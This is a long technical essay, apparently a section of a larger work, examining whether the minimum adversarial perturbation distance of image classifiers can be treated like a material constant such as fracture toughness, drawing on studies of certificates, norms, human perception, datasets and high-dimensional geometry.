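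Zargarbashi and colleagues use proxy certificates to reduce the two thousand network runs that smoothing needs per image. A proxy is a quick test, such as whether the top score exceeds a threshold. They tune the threshold on a set of unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5 per cent of future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has flipped their answer. On ImageNet, with an l2 radius of 0.14, the certificate takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, though choosing the label still takes another 50. The proxy approves 56.1 per cent of inputs, while full smoothing certifies 70.1 per cent.

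Because the 5 per cent limit holds only over many inputs, a proxy certificate can keep down the error rate of a deployed system but gives no lower bound on ρ(x) for any particular image.

### How far apart the bounds are

For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, full certificates cover 70.1 per cent of inputs at a radius of 0.14. Each of the other inputs may have an adversarial example within that radius, or the method may have failed to prove that it has none. The share of inputs with a stable answer is therefore between 70 and 100 per cent, and only attacks on the same smoothed classifier could lower the upper bound. A perturbation of size 0.14, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255.

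Certified accuracy, the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified, was 56.1 per cent. In the same comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues quote 35.0 per cent for a network that Kai Hu and colleagues built in 2023 to have a small, known Lipschitz constant L. Hu's network needs only one run per image and no sampling. Its architecture is different, so the two figures don't measure the same material, but it comes closest to having a usable 1/L at this scale.

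An ordinary large network has neither smoothing nor a controlled Lipschitz constant. Bosman and colleagues say that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. The best proven lower bound for such a model is effectively zero, so the gap between the bounds is as wide as the smallest distance any attack has found.

The first condition for a material constant was that its value must not depend on the measuring method. The minimum perturbation distance is better placed to meet this condition than K_Ic in one respect. ρ(x) has a true value by definition once the network, the input and the norm are fixed, whereas ASTM has no accepted true value of K_Ic to check a test against. Exact verifiers can find ρ(x) for small networks, and the results from two correct verifiers will differ less than K_Ic measurements from two metallurgical laboratories.

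For large networks, the distance does not meet the condition. Results from the nine laboratories in the ASTM trials scattered by 4 to 7 per cent, and averaging them reduces the scatter. Attacks can only overestimate the distance, by an unknown amount, so the smallest result from several attacks is more accurate than their average. The result also depends on the attack, its implementation and the computing budget, and it can fall whenever someone publishes a better attack. A usable table entry for such a network would have to give an interval and the methods used, such as "at most 0.7, by FAB with 100 restarts; at least 0.4, by proof", though for most large models the lower bound would be missing.

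## How the distance depends on the norm

An entry such as "at most 0.7" is meaningless without a norm. This isn't necessarily a serious defect, since a toughness of 30 is also meaningless without a unit. American engineers often quote K_Ic in ksi√in, and dividing a value in MPa√m by about 1.1 converts it to that unit. If norms worked like units, a single factor would convert every l2 distance into an l-infinity distance. This can be checked exactly for linear classifiers.

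### The distance to a flat boundary

In a linear classifier with two classes, the class scores differ by w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each number in the input x. The sign of this difference decides the class, and its absolute value is the margin m. A change e to the input reaches the boundary when w·e cancels the difference, which requires |w·e| = m. The smallest such change depends on which norm measures its size.

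- In the l-infinity norm, an attacker with a limit of ε can change every number by ε at once, each in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance is m/‖w‖₁.
- In the l1 norm, the attacker has a total of ε to divide among the numbers. The best choice is to spend it all where the weight is largest, and the distance is m/‖w‖_∞.
- In the l2 norm, the best change points straight against w, and the distance is m/‖w‖₂.

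Hölder's inequality covers all these cases. It states that |w·e| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖e‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since |w·e| has to equal m, the change must have a size of at least m/‖w‖_q, and some change always achieves this. Hence

ρ_p(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The l1 and l-infinity norms are each other's duals, and the l2 norm is its own. (The formula ignores the limits on brightness, which can only make the true distance larger.)

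A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose classifier A gives each number a weight of 1, while classifier B gives one number a weight of 55.4, which is √3072, and the rest a weight of 0. Both have a margin of 5.54 at some image.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w, A | Dual norm of w, B | Distance, A | Distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 55.4 | 5.54 | 0.1 |
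| l2 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| l-infinity | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.0018 | 0.1 |

The two classifiers are equally robust in the l2 norm. In the l-infinity norm, B is about 55 times more robust, because A adds up thousands of tiny changes, each less than half a brightness level out of 255. In the l1 norm, A is about 55 times more robust, because an attacker on B can put the whole change into the one input value B depends on. An evaluator who allowed l-infinity changes of 8/255 would pass B and fail A, while one who allowed l1 changes of size 4 would pass A and fail B.

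The l2 distance is 55 times the l-infinity distance for A and equal to it for B, so no fixed factor converts one distance to the other.

### Converting between norms

What does hold in general is a pair of inequalities. For any change e to d numbers,

‖e‖_∞ ≤ ‖e‖₂ ≤ √d ‖e‖_∞ and ‖e‖₂ ≤ ‖e‖₁ ≤ √d ‖e‖₂.

The sizes on the left are equal when only one number changes, and the upper limits apply when all numbers change by the same amount. The same inequalities hold for the minimum distances of any network, linear or not:

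ρ_∞ ≤ ρ₂ ≤ √d ρ_∞ and ρ₂ ≤ ρ₁ ≤ √d ρ₂.

For example, the smallest l-infinity change that alters the answer has an l2 size of at most √d ρ_∞, so the smallest l2 change that alters it cannot be larger than that. Classifiers A and B lie at opposite ends of these ranges, so narrowing the ranges requires knowing more about the network.

The ranges widen with the number of inputs. The factor √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and almost 390 for a typical ImageNet input. If a verifier proves that no l-infinity change of up to 8/255 alters the answer for a CIFAR-10 image, the proof guarantees an l2 distance of only 0.031. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests l2 changes of up to 0.5, sixteen times as large. Conversely, a proof for l2 changes of up to 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity distance of 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.33/255 on ImageNet.

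The fourth condition for a material constant was a formula for applying a measured value to other shapes and loads. For a shallow edge crack, the handbook gives Y as 1.12. The corresponding factor between distances in two norms can be anywhere from 1 to √d, and finding it for a particular network and image generally requires a second measurement.

Experiments on real networks have not shown a typical factor either. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, reran three l1 attacks with the same total budget but a cap on the change to any single number. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, the tightest cap that preserved at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success rate ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, depending on the attack and the network. The largest single change typically fell by 80 per cent, and the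 changes spread over nearly three times as many numbers. The same network can therefore fail under changes that have similar l1 sizes but very different l-infinity sizes.

For one vision transformer, an attack succeeded on 67 per cent of images with the cap and only 64 per cent without it. Every change allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some changes that would have worked, and its l1 distances overestimated the minimum.

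### What a norm is supposed to represent

The choice of norm needs a justification if it can reverse a ranking. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes norms as both a substitute for human perception and a somewhat arbitrary limit on attackers. Perception is irrelevant to data such as network traffic, so the paper instead limits attackers to feature values, such as packet rates, that already occur in a given class of traffic. For images, the usual justification is perception. Tjeng and colleagues, for instance, define the minimum distance using a measure of perceptual similarity, but adopt the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms because they are the most common.

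Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that Lp-norms do not measure perceptual similarity, because images that look alike can be far apart and images that are close together can look different. As evidence that similar images can be far apart, they cite CIFAR-10 pictures that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. A dog still looks like the same dog, but the l2 distance from the original is at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4, and at least one pixel value has changed by 0.87 or more.

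No useful l-infinity radius could include such a rotation. Changing each brightness value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so a network whose answers never changed within that distance would have to put every image in the same class.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether close images look alike by asking 399 people recruited online to label 25 pictures each. One group saw the originals. A second saw pictures altered to fool a network while still looking like the originals, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount to mislead people as well. The last three columns give the participants' average accuracy.

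| Norm and data | Size of change | Originals (%) | Altered to look similar (%) | Altered to look different (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

These changes are large by current standards. The l-infinity limit is about three times the usual 8/255, and the l2 limit is twelve times RobustBench's, so the study does not show that people misread images changed by the usual amounts. But within each row, the changes to the two altered groups are nearly the same size, while people's accuracy on them differs by 32 to 94 percentage points.

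Switching to another norm changes which comparisons go wrong but doesn't solve the problem. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared MNIST digits and found pairs from different classes, such as a 4 and a 9, that were closer in the l0, l1 and l2 norms than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself. The l-infinity norm did better in that comparison, but Goodfellow notes that l0 and l1 can do better in others. Sharif and colleagues also considered structural similarity, a score designed to match people's judgments of image quality. A picture of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy scored only 0.36 out of 1, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89.

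### When a larger radius is an error

A network's distance can be too large if an image of another class can lie close to the original. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an input changed so that its true class is different but the network's answer stays the same. They made images of different things for which an ImageNet network gave identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes, though they didn't limit the size of the change.

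Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such examples within the usual limits. They begin with a classifier that gives every input the same answer. No change to the input alters that answer, so ρ(x) is infinite everywhere, but the classifier is useless. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel pure black or pure white. Small brightness changes rarely affect it, so it is very robust in the l-infinity norm. But a 1 and a 4 that a person can easily tell apart may become identical after the rounding.

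*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. A perfect classifier must change its answer there, so its ρ(x) is at most ε*(x). If a network's ρ(x) is greater than ε*(x), the network misclassifies some image within ρ(x) of x. Fracture toughness has no such upper limit, because there is no load at which a girder ought to break.

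To find out how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits. For each one, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits. Changing every pixel by up to 0.4 succeeded for 37. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit, 88 per cent of the edits succeeded.

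They then tested a network proven to label 87 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly under every l-infinity change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96 per cent of the 100 automatically altered images but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the hand-edited images. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees a label that people would no longer give.

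A change of 0.4 is very large. Requiring robustness only within a smaller radius avoids the contradiction with ε*(x), but allows the network to fail on larger changes that people would ignore. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained against l-infinity changes of less than 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than undefended networks. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem without removing it.

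A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Their argument is essentially that, with such a measure and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

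One can get around this in a simple model where the direction that carries the class signal is known. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) adds a second limit, on how far a change may move the input along that direction, but nobody can specify the direction for photographs.

### The plateau on CIFAR-10

Does the problem also arise at the sizes that researchers normally test? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stuck near 71 per cent for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data while attacking them, and fitted the resulting loss with

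L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants, though B and E also depend on image quality. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving E. With perfect synthetic images, E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the paper's best network took, so the prediction is a very long extrapolation.

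Their best network reached 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack, so attacks succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images. They judged 727 of them invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable, and in 39 per cent of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people would have correctly labelled the 7,371 images on which the attacks failed, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 per cent.

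The match with the predicted plateau is suggestive but not strong evidence, because three colleagues are a small sample, they also misread some of the originals, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. The invalid images matter more here because they suggest that 8/255 is larger than ε*(x) for about 7 per cent of the test images. A robust accuracy of 100 per cent would therefore require the network to give those images labels that people no longer recognise in them. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49 per cent.

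Results have improved only slightly since then. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97 per cent with a vision transformer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28 per cent for the top RobustBench entry, a network modified after training by a method from *MeanSparse* (2024). That network classifies 93.6 per cent of unchanged images correctly, against 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. The newest of the 98 networks Bunzel took from the leaderboard for this test date from 2024, so unlisted work may have done better. The known record is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau, so invalid images explain only part of the shortfall.

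### Norms and loading modes

One can defend the distance as a property of the network by pointing out that fracture toughness also has several values. K_Ic is the critical value for a crack that a load pulls open, and sliding and tearing have their own critical values. Engineers still treat toughness as a property of the metal. By the same reasoning, a table could list separate l1, l2 and l-infinity distances for each network.

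This is a fair answer to the complaint that one number doesn't cover every norm. But the list of loading modes is complete, and that is why it is useful. The two faces of a crack can move relative to each other in three independent directions, so any relative motion is a sum of opening, sliding and tearing. The stresses near the tip add up in the same way:

σ_ij = [K_I f_ij(θ) + K_II g_ij(θ) + K_III h_ij(θ)] / √(2πr).

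The functions f, g and h are fixed, so three numbers determine the leading term of the stress for any load on an elastic part. Engineers still need a rule for cracks under mixed loading and have several competing ones, but each depends on the load through the same three numbers.

A change to a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 independent components, and each norm reduces them to a single size. Every l_p norm also ignores the order and signs of the entries. Suppose classifier A gives an image a score of +5.54. Lowering all 3,072 numbers by 0.002 lowers the score by 6.1 and changes the answer. Lowering half of them by 0.002 and raising the other half by 0.002 leaves the score unchanged, although the two changes have the same size in every l_p norm. A table of distances is therefore enough to establish that a change is too small to matter, but not to predict the outcome of a larger change, even if the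 table includes every l_p norm.

Sharif and colleagues point out that combining norms does not make distance match human perception. A threat model that allows only changes that are small in both the l2 and l-infinity norms excludes a rotated picture of a dog, even though people still see the same dog. A threat model that allows changes that are small in either norm includes any picture that is close in one of them but shows something else.

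Many changes have no natural norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that no single, easily defined type of change is likely to be enough, and mentions fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are hard to specify mathematically. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs, with no limit on the size of the change. Six people still identified more than 93 per cent of the objects at every opacity, while the accuracy of most of the networks compared often fell sharply even under the faintest pattern. Further training on such patterns made networks more robust to new arrangements of the shapes but not to new colours. A list of modes for images might therefore need separate entries for different colour schemes of the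 same pattern.

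## How the distance depends on the data

A network's average distance depends on which inputs are in the test set. For cracked plates, the formula for K corrects for each crack. Nobody has an equivalent formula for photographs, so only experiments can show how much the data matter.

### Variation between inputs

Bosman and colleagues used a verifier to measure distances for 12 small MNIST networks with standard, non-adversarial training. For each network, they took 100 training images and 100 test images and dropped those it misclassified. They tried l-infinity perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 and recorded, for each image, the largest size at which the verifier could prove that the classification would not change.

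The mean distance on test images ranged from 0.027 for the weakest network to 0.068 for the strongest. Distances also varied widely between images for the same network. The standard deviation was 41 to 73 per cent of the mean in the five networks for which it was published. For comparison, the toughness distribution that ASTM uses for steels in the brittle range has a standard deviation of 28 per cent of its mean, when the mean is measured from the lower limit K_min.

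A material constant can have a wide scatter if the scatter follows a known law. Bosman and colleagues tested whether the distances follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. With about 100 images per network, they found no significant departure from it in 11 of the 12 networks. When they measured 400 further images for five networks, the fit failed. They attribute this to the test, which becomes too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. But a larger sample also reveals real departures that a small one misses, so the log-normal law is probably just a fair approximation.

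The log-normal distribution is a poor approximation for the smallest distances, which matter most to an attacker. One network had a mean distance of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 over 95 training images, and its smallest distance was between 0.003 and 0.005. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would produce a distance below 0.005 less than once in a million images. The goodness-of-fit test measures the largest gap between the measured and fitted curves, so one outlier hardly affects it.

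Training also changes the mean distance and the shape of the distribution. Adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image before the network learns from it, raised the strongest network's mean distance from about 0.07 to 0.29. Afterward, the test-image distances no longer fitted a log-normal distribution for either of the two MNIST architectures that Bosman and colleagues retrained. The distances for a traffic-sign network fitted one only after adversarial training, but the verifier failed on some of the relevant perturbation sizes for two thirds of that network's test images.

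The distances are repeatable when the network and the source of the images stay the same. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distances for training and test images, and the samples of 100 and 400 images gave similar means, such as 0.072 and 0.067 for one network. The spread of distances for a given network and dataset can therefore be estimated fairly well, except in the lower tail.

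A correction for each image, like the factor Y for each shape of cracked part, would let an evaluator separate the network's contribution from the image's. This would work only if the same images were fragile for different networks. Bosman and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 if the images have the same order of fragility for two networks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On test images, the correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. An image that is fragile for one network is therefore only somewhat more likely to be fragile for another, so no single correction per image would work.

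### Altered images with the same meaning

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the whole dataset while leaving its content recognisable. They blurred the edges of MNIST digits with filters of increasing width, and also made a version with only pure black and white pixels. For CIFAR-10 they changed the saturation by replacing each brightness value x with

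sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. Larger values of p push each pixel's brightness towards 0 or 1, and smaller values pull it towards 0.5. At p = 8, for example, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.83.

On each version they trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on that version. They measured robust accuracy under PGD attacks with l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

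| Version of the data | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, filter width 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, filter width 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
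| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Across the CIFAR-10 versions in the table, accuracy under ordinary training varies by about 2 percentage points and robust accuracy by 46. The robust accuracy of 79.4 per cent at p = 16 is higher than the 75.28 per cent of the top RobustBench entry on ordinary CIFAR-10, though Ding and colleagues used a weaker attack than RobustBench does. Most of that gain came from making the pictures harsher, with no change to the architecture or training method.

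Changes in image brightness can have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 pictures by raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, as photo software does to correct exposure. Accuracy after ordinary training hardly changed, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely.

A network trained on a harder task can also be more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7 per cent accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3 per cent robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced each picture to its outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3 per cent, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6 per cent.

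Ding and colleagues retrained the network for each version of the data, so their experiment doesn't trace how one network's distances change. It does show that architecture and training method together don't determine a network's robustness. A robustness figure for a training method is therefore incomplete without the dataset, just as a toughness figure for a heat treatment is incomplete without the alloy.

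Part of the explanation is mathematical. A reversible transformation of the data leaves the best possible accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo it first, but it can change the best possible robustness by moving images closer together or further apart. Suppose that inputs of CIFAR-10 size, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, are spread evenly over all possible values, and that the class depends only on whether the first number exceeds 1/2. An attacker who can change every number by up to 8/255 can then change the class of about 6 per cent of inputs. Ding and colleagues rearrange the inputs one for one so that the class depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds half its maximum. A perfect classifier still exists, but by their bound the attacker can now change the class of at least 92 per cent of inputs, because the small changes to each number add up.

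Transforming the data while keeping the norm is equivalent to keeping the data and changing how distance is measured. The choice of norm and the choice of data are therefore partly the same choice, and a distance in brightness units depends on how brightness is encoded.

Ding and colleagues looked for a property of the data that would predict robust accuracy. Letting the attack push brightness beyond the usual limits of 0 and 1, which gives it more room on saturated images, lowered robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 only from 79.7 to 79.4 per cent. They also measured how far apart the classes were, using the average l2 distance from images to their nearest neighbours in other classes. This distance generally rose with robust accuracy. To test whether it explained the differences, they rescaled the brightness of two of three MNIST versions so that all three had a class distance of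 7.12. Robust accuracy was still 91.3 per cent for the blurred digits, 94.6 for the originals and 98.6 for the black-and-white ones. Attacks therefore succeeded about six times as often on the blurred digits as on the black-and-white ones.

### Images the network has already seen

The distance can even depend on whether an image was used in training. The adversarially trained network in the table had a robust accuracy of 90.3 per cent on the original CIFAR-10 training images and 43.2 per cent on the test images. A much narrower network scored 32.4 and 35.0 per cent on the same two sets. The wider network had learned to keep the decision boundary away from its training images, but much of this did not carry over to new ones. Bosman and colleagues found no such difference, but their samples were small and most of their reliable results concern MNIST.

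Adding training data narrows the gap. Ding and colleagues trained networks on anywhere from 1,000 images to the full training set. On MNIST, robust accuracy on test images levelled off at about 27,000 training images. On CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full training set, and Bartoldson and colleagues later raised it further with large numbers of synthetic images. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have different distances because one was trained on more images.

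### A limit set by geometry

The data may also limit how robust any network can be. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this with an artificial task. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The spheres have d dimensions, with d = 500 in the main experiments.

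A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new points. An attack then moved points while keeping each on its own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. For points on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Their theorem relates the average distance to the error rate μ, the share of the inner sphere that the network gets wrong. For any classifier with an error rate of at most one half, the average l2 distance to the nearest error is at most about

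Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, as in randomised smoothing.

This is because the squares of a point's d coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. Nearly all of the sphere's surface is therefore close to any given equator. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface starts 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error. Doubling that distance requires reducing the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

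Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. On this dataset, then, an evaluator who knows the error rate learns almost nothing more from the distance.

The theorem does not limit a network that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler network suited to the task, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). It learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random tests, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. The errors along different axes cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can look for a point where they don't. When they started the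 network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps, while its average loss continued to improve.

### Limits for images

Photographs do not lie on spheres, so Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a more general assumption. They suppose that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of random normal numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. If the generator is smooth, so that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt, and no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier

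share of images with ρ(x) ≤ η is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L, the share is 83 per cent. If L is 1 and the latent vector has 100 numbers, a typical image has a length of about 10, so a change one-fifth as long is enough to alter the answer for most images.

The bound on the average distance in latent space also depends on the task. For equally common classes, it falls by about a quarter as the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000.

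Fawzi and colleagues compared this ceiling with the distances for real networks, using generated pictures like those in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table below gives the 25th percentile of the distance as a share of the picture's length, so a quarter of the pictures have smaller values. In the fourth column, the changed picture must also be one that the generator can produce.

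| Data | Network | Ceiling for any classifier | Distance within generated pictures | Distance for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's distance is 1/500 of the ceiling, and the adversarially trained network's is 1/50. Fawzi and colleagues think the ceiling is too high because their estimate of smoothness is cautious. They also prove that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can make, its distance for arbitrary changes is at least half its distance for changes that stay within generated pictures. This would raise the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's distance for arbitrary changes from 0.00020 to about 0.003. Since a known modification would make the network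 so much less fragile, the geometry of the data can hardly be the main reason for its fragility.

The 1/√d limit in the sphere theorem is relative to the radius of the sphere. The length of a picture grows roughly in proportion to √d if its average brightness stays the same, so the absolute limit does not shrink as d grows. Ding and colleagues give an absolute limit for inputs spread evenly over all brightness values and ten equally common classes. An l2 change of 0.5 is enough to alter a perfectly accurate classifier's answer for at least 94 per cent of these inputs, whatever the number of pixels.

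The uneven spread of real images makes a large difference. Ding and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white MNIST digits, using l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and its proven robust error was 3.00 per cent. The same method gave 37.70 per cent on the original digits. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) states that earlier geometric studies, including those of Gilmer and Fawzi, don't directly address the role of input dimension.

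### Why random noise is mostly harmless

High-dimensional geometry explains why noise of the same size as an adversarial change rarely has any effect. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and an l2 distance of 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, but noise has a random direction. Its component perpendicular to the boundary is typically its length divided by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so noise of length 0.1 moves the image only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary.

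Random noise of length 1, ten times as long as the adversarial change, would cross the boundary about once in 70 million tries. Noise of length 5.5 would cross it in 16 per cent of tries. A network can therefore pass every practical test with random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to almost every input.

Good classifiers also have this gap between random noise and worst-case changes. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a neural network with an optimal classifier on artificial data. The optimal classifier tolerates random noise of length proportional to d and worst-case changes of length proportional to √d. The network tolerates random noise of length proportional to √d and worst-case changes of roughly constant length. For both classifiers, random noise has to be about √d times longer than a worst-case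 change to cause an error, so this ratio can't explain why the network is less robust.

### The case for blaming the network

A network can keep its distances large only if images of different classes are far enough apart. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that, in several standard image datasets, images of different classes were more than twice as far apart in the l-infinity norm as the largest changes researchers usually test. A classifier that is accurate and robust on those images therefore exists, and the failure to find it is due to training.

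This argument is strong for the images in the datasets but weaker for images in general. Ding and colleagues note that the l-infinity distance between two pictures is nearly always close to 1, since a single pixel can determine it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people could no longer recognise some attacked images, which suggests that some CIFAR-10 photographs have ambiguous images within 8/255 of them.

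The sphere task gives a clearer example, because its data allow a robust classifier that standard networks did not find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest number of points. The method relies on the distance between two random points on a sphere of radius r, which is almost always about 1.41r and hardly changes when one of them moves slightly. Copying the label of the nearest training point would fail, because a point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones.

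*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) suggests that networks go wrong in directions that lead away from natural data. Such data often vary in far fewer ways than there are input numbers, so they fill only a thin sheet in the space of all inputs. Training teaches the network where to put the boundary on the sheet but gives it little information about the many directions that lead off it. In the table above, the distance for any change is up to 30 times smaller than the distance within generated pictures, which fits this account.

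Gao and colleagues work out one mechanism in detail in a paper accepted for ICLR in 2026 (University of Iowa, 2026). In their example, each input is the sum of d random vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and the class is the sign on the last vector. Flipping that sign moves the input a long way, because each vector is about √d long.

The output of a linear network that gives exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other cannot depend on the other d − 1 signs, so it depends only on the input's component along the one direction perpendicular to all of their vectors. The last vector extends only about 1 unit in that direction. A perturbation of size about 1 can therefore change the network's answer, while a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest possible input would tolerate a perturbation proportional to √d. The network uses only a small part of the available evidence, which Gao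 and colleagues call feature compression, so an attacker needs to alter only that part.

In 18 small trained networks with d = 12, the tolerated change averaged 0.36 of the last vector's length, and the theory predicted 0.33. A nonlinear network with d = 17 failed when the change reached about 0.15 of that length, also close to the prediction. Gao and colleagues also report that the theory agrees with measurements on MNIST and ImageNet networks.

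The theorem for linear networks is exact, but it partly reflects the limits of those networks, since no other direction gives the right outputs. For nonlinear networks, the argument requires the gradients to stay roughly the same size along the way. The optimal classifier also has to find the nearest of 2^d possible inputs. Checking them one by one is infeasible when d is in the thousands, so some of the missing robustness may be unattainable in practice. Still, the example shows that two classifiers with perfect accuracy on the same data can differ in distance by a factor of √d, so the data alone do not determine the distance.

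### Regularities across networks and datasets

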